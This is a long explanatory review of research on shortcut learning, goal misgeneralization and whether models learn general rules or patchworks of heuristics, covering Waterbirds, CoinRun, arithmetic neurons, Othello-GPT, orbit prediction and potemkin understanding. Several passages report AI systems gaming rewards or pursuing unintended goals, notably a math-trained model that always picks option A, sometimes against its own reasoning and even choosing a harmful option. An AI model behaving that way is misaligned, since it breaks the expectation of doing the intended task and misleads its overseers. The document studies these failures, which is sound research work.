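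Exceptions still help if the training method gives them enough weight. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, and with early stopping it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reported that the method's worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with the exceptional images and 27.6% without them, because Group DRO then had no exceptions to give more weight to.

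Some errors on Waterbirds, however, come from wrong labels rather than from the network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known mistake in the dataset, which labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

### Having a feature and using it

A network that classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird might not have learned what ducks look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by testing networks on the same birds on a plain gray background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four ways of training the network.

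| Training images | Tested on birds with backgrounds | Tested on birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird did badly on test images where they didn't match. But it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained without that correlation when the background was removed.

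The earlier layers of these classifiers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up, with a weight for each, to give a score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If positive scores mean "waterbird", and a duck contributes +2 and a forest −3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the image as "landbird", even though it detected the duck.

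If that is the whole problem, changing the weights should be enough to fix it. The team kept the earlier layers and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background does help predict the label when the groups appear in their training proportions.

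A network can therefore have a feature without using it much. It has the feature if a simple classifier can recover it from the network's internal activity, as the new last layer did. It uses the feature if changing only that feature changes the answer. An assistant that refuses requests because of alarming words might also have a feature for harm, and a modest number of well-chosen labels could then correct the assistant. But finding a feature for harm in an assistant wouldn't show that its refusals depend on harm.

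This result has limits. The networks had trained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds, so they may have learned to recognize birds there. To test networks without this earlier training, the team used images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the intended feature, which was harder to classify. When the halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top and got 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half when it showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When even 1% of the training images were mismatched, a new last layer could recover cars and trucks as well.

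Retraining the last layer helped less on some other tasks. For a classifier of toxic comments, where the label correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or women, worst-group accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 70.1%. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they may call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on images with altered textures raised it to 81.4%.

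The network in the last row of the table was trained only on gray backgrounds, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy fell to 75.2% when other backgrounds appeared. A low score on unusual images can therefore come from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a shortcut.

### The agent that runs past the coin

A system that acts can go wrong in the same way, with more serious results, because it may skillfully pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or monster ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

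In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels until it reliably reached the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

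This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. An agent that ran into the first monster would instead show a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

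The raw success rate can be misleading here. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* while testing a remedy. Their standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often on the way. They suggested that the agent's 3.6-point lead might come entirely from being better at staying alive. They scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so their rates don't carry over to the original experiment.

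Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. The agent that was trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost as much reward as when the coin was visible, so it was not using the coin to decide where to go.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But its critic, a second component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate. The same rewards had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin in one agent.

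### How much variation is enough?

A little variety in training greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels improved results greatly, and that higher shares improved them further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position in every level. When they spread its positions evenly over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was, including where no coin had appeared during training.

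The number of exceptions may be one reason 2% helped so much in CoinRun when 5% was too little in Waterbirds. Two percent of CoinRun's 100,000 levels is 2,000, whereas Waterbirds has only 240 exceptional images, few enough for a large network to memorize.

No particular percentage is safe in general, though. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese around within a region near that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. In training,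 collecting keys had only been a means to the reward, but it had almost always been useful.

Sometimes no answer is clearly the intended one. An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Its designers might have wanted either, and the agent could not have learned which from its training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular color and shape, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so which of two simple features matters more depends on details of the setup. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose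 more often, and these predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Most of the agents were trained on one goal and then on another, and the first goal still influenced their choices after the second stage. Large language models also train in stages, so an early shortcut could perhaps outlast later training in them too, but these agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

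### Do large pretrained models take the same shortcuts?

On Waterbirds itself, large image models now do much better. According to *A²* (2026), the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion parameters, had a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 78.7% for one with 21 million. Both figures come from using only the center of each picture, where the birds usually are. With random crops, the small model scored 32.4%, so some of the improvement may come from how the pictures are cropped.

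Pretraining can also help when the training images contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and made its representations insensitive to the background, which someone had to choose as the feature to ignore. Worst-group accuracy was then nearly the same whether the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images or in all of them. During pretraining, CLIP had presumably seen many birds and backgrounds in other combinations.

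Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions, made option A correct every time, and rewarded models for correct answers. Always choosing A therefore earned the same reward as solving the problems. They then tested the models on new problems with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. A copy trained with shuffled answers got about 67%. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, kept high accuracy under the same training.

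Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, a second model acting as judge found that in 66% of cases the reasoning supported the correct answer but the choice was wrong. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put this at 19%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the stricter check found no such cases in the copy trained on shuffled answers. In these cases the model had the correct answer, since it wrote it down, but didn't use it to make the final choice. The training may have encouraged this, because it started with a stage in which models gave only a letter, and it never rewarded the quality of the reasoning.

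The habit also spread beyond math. Mishra and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a single prompt with a choice between a harmful option and honest work, and sampled it 50 times in each order. The model picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was listed as A and never when it was listed as B, which shows a preference for a position rather than for harm. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers fixed some models, but two of the runs with this model still chose A on about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

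So a modern language model can still come to rely on a perfectly correlated shortcut, though some models resist it. All the models in this experiment were small by 2026 standards, and the Qwen and Llama models differed enough that extrapolating from size alone is risky.

### From planted correlations to natural ones

When researchers plant a correlation, they know both features and can change one at a time, so they can show that a failure is possible and find its cause. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went further and planted the failure itself. They trained a small language model to answer in one of two personas, chosen at random. One answered questions marked "A" correctly and refused those marked "B", and the other did the reverse. The team then rewarded correct answers to questions marked "A". Accuracy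 on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions marked "B" fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the mark. The training changed which persona the model adopted but did not remove its ability to answer the questions.

The team calls such models existence proofs and says they may not resemble natural failures. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are little evidence of how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. They suggest estimating how often it occurs by varying many features that were fixed during training and counting how many change the system's goal.

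Researchers have also looked for shortcuts in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 picture questions that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had answered wrongly. They looked for errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, such as saying it is raining in a sunny picture because someone is holding an umbrella. They then generated new pictures with and without the misleading feature, and kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cases, about 1% of the errors. The true share of errors caused by spurious correlations is probably higher, because the filters were strict.

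The team then tested 15 models from that period on newly generated pictures containing the misleading features. OpenAI's o3, which wasn't used in the selection, got 50.0% right, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. The ordinary questions were about other pictures, so the misleading features may not account for the whole gap. Stronger models have since replaced all 15, but the experiment shows that broad pretraining hadn't removed shortcuts by 2025.

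Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the misleading pictures and tested it on correlations it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which they take as a sign that it had learned to avoid shortcuts in general. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. In the new training data, the most obvious feature always suggested the wrong answer, so the rule "distrust the obvious answer" would also have fitted every label.

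## Do accurate models contain one general rule or many narrow ones?

The classifiers and agents that took shortcuts had each learned a simple wrong rule, and a well-chosen test exposed it. A patchwork of narrow rules is harder to detect, because thousands of them can cover nearly every case a tester tries. Researchers have therefore examined models that predict well in arithmetic, board games, navigation and physics, where they already know the correct general rule and can check whether the model has learned it.

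### Subtraction by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models, which included the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, had to answer without writing out any steps. To find which parts of a model mattered, the team ran it on one problem while replacing a single part's activity with that part's activity from another problem. They counted the part as important if the replacement shifted the output toward the other problem's answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons in each of the layers that produce the answer were enough for each arithmetic operation.

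Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others fire when the first number is even. The team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns, and called the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

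Four rules like this are enough to show how rough rules can give an exact answer. In this simplified version, the first is the neuron just described and the other three are invented. Each rule gives one vote to every number it favors.

| Rule that fires for 226 − 68 | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
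| Both numbers are even, so the result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The last digits are 6 and 8, so the result ends in 8 | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No single rule picks out 158, but it is the only number that gets all four votes. Removing the rule about even numbers changes nothing, since any number that ends in 8 is even. But if the second rule fails to fire, 158 ties with 168 and 178. And if no rule covers results around 1,158, every number ending in 8 ties for 1,226 − 68. The method taught in school, subtracting digit by digit and borrowing when necessary, works for numbers of any length.

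The real neurons behaved similarly. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit that type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other types still raised the correct answer's score, which is partly why accuracy didn't fall further. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules, but those neurons did slightly less to raise the correct answer's score.

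Anthropic's Claude seems to have used rules of thumb too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. A second rule, that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, would be enough to correct 92 to 95.

A narrow rule can still be fairly abstract. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that in Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the heuristic neurons mostly follow the same patterns whether the problem is in digits, words or code. But these models are small by 2026 standards, and a model that writes out its working can carry and borrow in its written steps. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the school method needs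 separate digits.

### An exact method for clock arithmetic

Some small networks learn an exact method. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 if there are twelve hours. A network trained on some of the possible sums first memorizes them and fails on the rest. Much later in training, it starts to get the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

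In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned for a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers *k*. For each *k*, this reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer. With *k* = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, but a wrong answer that does well for one *k* does worse for others, so the sum over several values separates them.

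This network also adds up several overlapping partial scores, so a model with many parts isn't necessarily a patchwork of narrow rules. Every part of this network applies to all 113² = 12,769 possible sums, and one piece of trigonometry explains why all the answers are right. In the bag of heuristics, by contrast, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes nothing to most problems.

Nikankin and colleagues doubt that findings from such specialized networks carry over to general language models. They accept that language models also use wave-like features for addition, but think these are only part of a larger mechanism. They also looked for a late switch from one method to another in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, and didn't find one. The heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's accuracy from the earliest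 copy that was good at arithmetic onward.

### A board inside the model

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the version trained on random games and found that it predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

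The model's internal activity encodes the board, although the model could have learned only which moves tend to follow which. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a small classifier (a probe) trained on that activity could recover the state of every square. When the researchers edited the encoded board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The edit is stronger evidence than the probe because it shows that the model uses the encoded board to predict moves.

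Part of the board is easy to guess because a disc often still has the color it started with. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared the probe with a baseline that records who played where but never flips a disc. The evidence that the model encodes the board was strongest when the probe classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

The dispute is now mostly about how the model updates this board. A 2024 analysis found narrow rules. In one that Kumar and colleagues quote, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would use one rule for trapped lines anywhere on the board, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model has a bag of local heuristics instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to find legal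 moves. These accounts are compatible because many narrow rules can maintain a single representation that the rest of the model uses, just as many narrow detectors of poisonings and stolen passwords could feed one general representation of harm.

### Directions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions between intersections in Manhattan. The training data contained starting points, destinations and turns such as "north" or "east", but no map. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both gave valid routes for new trips at least 96% of the time, and a probe could usually identify the intersection a route had reached.

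Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination should allow the same next turns. On a test of this, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The team also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

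To imitate detours, the team replaced some of the models' chosen turns with other valid turns. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69% with 1% of turns replaced, and to 8% with 10% replaced. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in about a third of routes. That is close to the share that failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route invalid.

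The shortest-route model's training data contained no detours, whereas the random-walk model's contained many. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, even though its map was incoherent. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Variety in the training data mattered here, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin.

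The architecture matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan experiment with a model that had about as many parameters as the smaller original model, but 48 layers instead of 12. The deeper model did substantially better, perhaps because keeping track of a position takes many successive steps. But the test trips required less long-range planning than the original ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

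### Which law of gravity?

Kepler predicted the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

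Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best summarized its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time. They concluded that the transformer had piecemeal heuristics.

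Two 2026 studies give other explanations. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data, with each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. The model never learned accurately which tokens represented nearby coordinates, so it couldn't compute distances well. They instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates. A model given the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A model given only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

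The first of these models has learned something like Kepler's rule, which is also general and compact, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the second. So a model that lacks Newton's law may still have learned a general rule that suits its task, rather than many narrow ones. A rule based on ellipses would be less accurate, though, if a third large body disturbed the orbit.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the experiment but left the model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its internal activity. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the model after the further training. Every star in the additional data had the same mass, and training on that data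 weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance.

The formula recovered from the probe contained a 1/r² term, but also leftover terms. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses force to predict positions, since a network can have a feature without using it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that making a physical quantity easier to read from a model doesn't automatically make the model's long-run forecasts more reliable. Using learned equations of motion to generate each step did help, reducing the typical error in a pendulum's angle over 400 steps from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

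### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these cases, some change of task or input made the model fail. Kumar and colleagues describe two networks that no input would make fail. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and one line of descent led to a roughly symmetrical skull. The network that draws the skull takes a pixel's position and returns its color. Kumar's team trained a second network by standard methods to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

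The first network encodes the shape once and uses it for both sides of the face, whereas the second builds each side separately. Changing one weight in the first can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink, but changing one in the second produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because it splits information about one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other.

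They suspect that large language models are often organized this way. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly totaled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It might have learned a single procedure for counting, or just had more training on the missing cases, and we can't tell which from its answers.

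For large models, this is still a hypothesis. The skull networks are tiny, and a few failed prompts are weak evidence of how a model is organized. A fractured model can also behave perfectly, so better performance neither confirms nor refutes the idea. Testing it requires changing the models themselves.

### Telling a patchwork from a general rule

Compactness is the most obvious criterion. There are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000. A lookup table would need an entry for each, while the school method needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. The bag of heuristics, with about 3,200 important neurons for addition, falls in between, so compactness is a matter of degree. It also doesn't guarantee the right concept, because "contains an alarming word" is compact too. Some human concepts may not have a compact rule, so a model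 with many overlapping criteria for politeness might be matching people well.

An intervention can distinguish between rules that fit all the available data equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object moving in a circle. Gravity that weakens with the square of the distance can produce exactly the same motion as a spring-like force that grows with distance, so even an endless recording of the circle wouldn't show which force is acting. But if someone releases the object from rest at twice the radius, the spring-like force initially pulls it inward eight times as hard as gravity would.

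Researchers can also intervene on the model itself by disabling part of it. A model that uses many narrow rules should then fail mainly on the cases the disabled part covers, as the language models did in subtraction, whereas a model that uses one general rule should make errors on all kinds of cases. But an intervention tests only what someone thought to change. For example, the random-walk model handled detours well, so testing it with detours revealed little about how incoherent its map was.

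A third criterion is how easily a model learns related tasks. Vafa and colleagues briefly trained Othello models on small artificial tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same position. On this measure, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one (0.71). It was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84) and tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Across several architectures, models that scored better on such measures were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

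*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this tendency to training, which directly strengthens the features that help predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so training does little to directly encourage the model to distinguish them. A model trained only on verdicts about harm might likewise merge cases that get the same verdict for different reasons.

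The learning test also has a weakness, because learning a new task changes the model. Internò and colleagues found that extra training could make a model look better than it was. One model had failed to learn the dynamics of simulated exploding stars, and a linear probe for energy had an average error of about 140%. Extra training on energy reduced the error to 18%, so a tester who looked only at the final score would have credited the original model with knowledge it didn't have.

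## Do tests that show understanding in people show it in models?

Researchers can look for a patchwork by switching off a model's neurons or retraining it, but most people who rely on a model can do neither. They can only ask it questions and check the answers, as a teacher does with a student. Teachers have good reason to trust a well-designed exam, although it covers a tiny fraction of the questions they could have asked. Developers give language models many of the same exams and often interpret the scores the same way.

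### Why a short exam works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake.

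To make this precise, they call any rule for sorting valid uses of a concept from invalid ones an interpretation. An interpretation f gives each possible case x the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following is true:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

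In other words, only a person who has the concept will answer every question in S correctly.

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any poem with three lines". Then a single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it as a haiku. But a model might have learned to accept any three-line poem with 17 syllables. It would pass the test by rejecting the 18-syllable poem, and would still mistake a poem with lines of seven, five and five syllables for a haiku.

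Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but misinterprets the concept. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if any misunderstanding the model could have is one that people could have too.

The same problem arises with the four refusal rules. If a learner must hold one of those four, the questions about the ex's email and the frozen program form a keystone set, because only the "harm" rule requires refusing the email question while allowing the other. But a model with two narrow rules, one about other people's email and one about software, would also pass.

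Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's exam score predicts its score on similar exam questions, but they doubt that it predicts how well the model will use the concepts for anything else.

### Defining a concept and using it

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions to test understanding, on the assumption that people who can clearly define a concept can also use it. Seven language models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

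The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They judged whether something was an example of the concept, wrote examples that met certain constraints, and edited passages so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymed, answered correctly that it didn't.

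The models misclassified about 28% of the examples, and they failed at 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The team reported the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling makes the rate for guessing equal 1. They did not double the other two rates. Results varied a good deal between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed at 23% of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL at 62%.

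The experiment's main weakness is that it has no measured human baseline. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in an unfamiliar game. If this is common, giving a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people, and some of the models' failures are ones people make too. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than test scores. Some of the answer keys are also disputable. For the psychology questions, behavioral scientists labeled 40 responses from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even experts may disagree about whether someone's story shows a particular bias.

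The team did consider whether a definition is enough. In a simulation, they counted a model as passing the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it got ten more right. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly. However, getting ten in a row right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only 35% of the time.

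A separate measure, incoherence, needs no human labels. A model writes either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate query whether what it wrote is an example. The two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases, and the team again doubled this rate, reporting it as 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so in fewer than 2%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3.

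These results suggest that reasoning makes models more coherent, but a coherent model can still have the wrong concept. For example, the model that only checks for 17 syllables might write a poem with lines of seven, five and five syllables and then confirm that it is a haiku, which would give it an incoherence score of zero.

In another automated test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues double this rate and report it as 0.62. They consider it a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because the test misses any wrong answer that the model grades as correct. The rate is a lower bound only if every failure reflects a misunderstood concept, but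 a model can also overlook a subtle error because the question is hard.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates, because a current model might do much better at using the concepts it can define and still misunderstand some of them in ways that no person would.

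### Right answers from unintended rules

A tester can ask for the rule behind a particular answer instead of asking for a definition. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this with colored-grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

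François Chollet introduced puzzles of this kind in 2019 in a test called ARC, to measure humanlike abstract reasoning. An early version of o3 scored 88% on one set of ARC puzzles, and Chollet called its performance "a genuine breakthrough". Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

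The models received each grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each color. On this version, o3 got 77.1% of the answers right without code and 75.6% when it could run Python. People got 73% right. Without code, Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0%. Judged by its score alone, o3 seems to grasp these concepts at least as well as people do.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and sorted the rules by hand into three groups. Some rules used the concept the designers intended. Others used something else but still fitted all the demonstrations, and the rest didn't fit the demonstrations.

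In one puzzle, the right answer is the color in the middle of the input, and a typical person gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid. The rows in this table are invented, but they show how the rule can succeed and where it fails.

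| Row of colors | As the model receives it | Middle color | Answer from Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, gray, green, green | 3 3 5 3 3 | gray (5) | gray (5) |
| blue, yellow, orange | 1 4 7 | yellow (4) | yellow (4) |
| yellow, blue, orange | 4 1 7 | blue (1) | yellow (4) |

In the first row, 5 is the only number that occurs once. In the second, all three numbers occur once, and the second smallest happens to be in the middle. Swapping blue and yellow changes the middle color but not the answer Claude's rule gives. The rule also depends on the arbitrary choice of which digit stands for which color. Someone looking at the colors would have no reason to think that yellow comes between blue and orange.

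When o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or didn't fit the demonstrations. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Excluding the 19% of human rules that the team couldn't classify raises the human figure to about 9%.

The difference affected o3's answers too. Beger and colleagues' percentages imply that o3 got 96% of the grids right when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. Nearly all its answers matched its stated rules, so most of these errors came not from careless application but from the rules themselves, which fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the next case.

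The next case doesn't always expose an unintended rule, though. In one puzzle, the task was to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, since a shape partly covered by others has gaps. This rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail on a very similar puzzle in which the bottom shape wasn't the sparsest. In other puzzles, the models' rules had a separate case for each demonstration, with nothing connecting the cases.

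### When a low score hides the right concept

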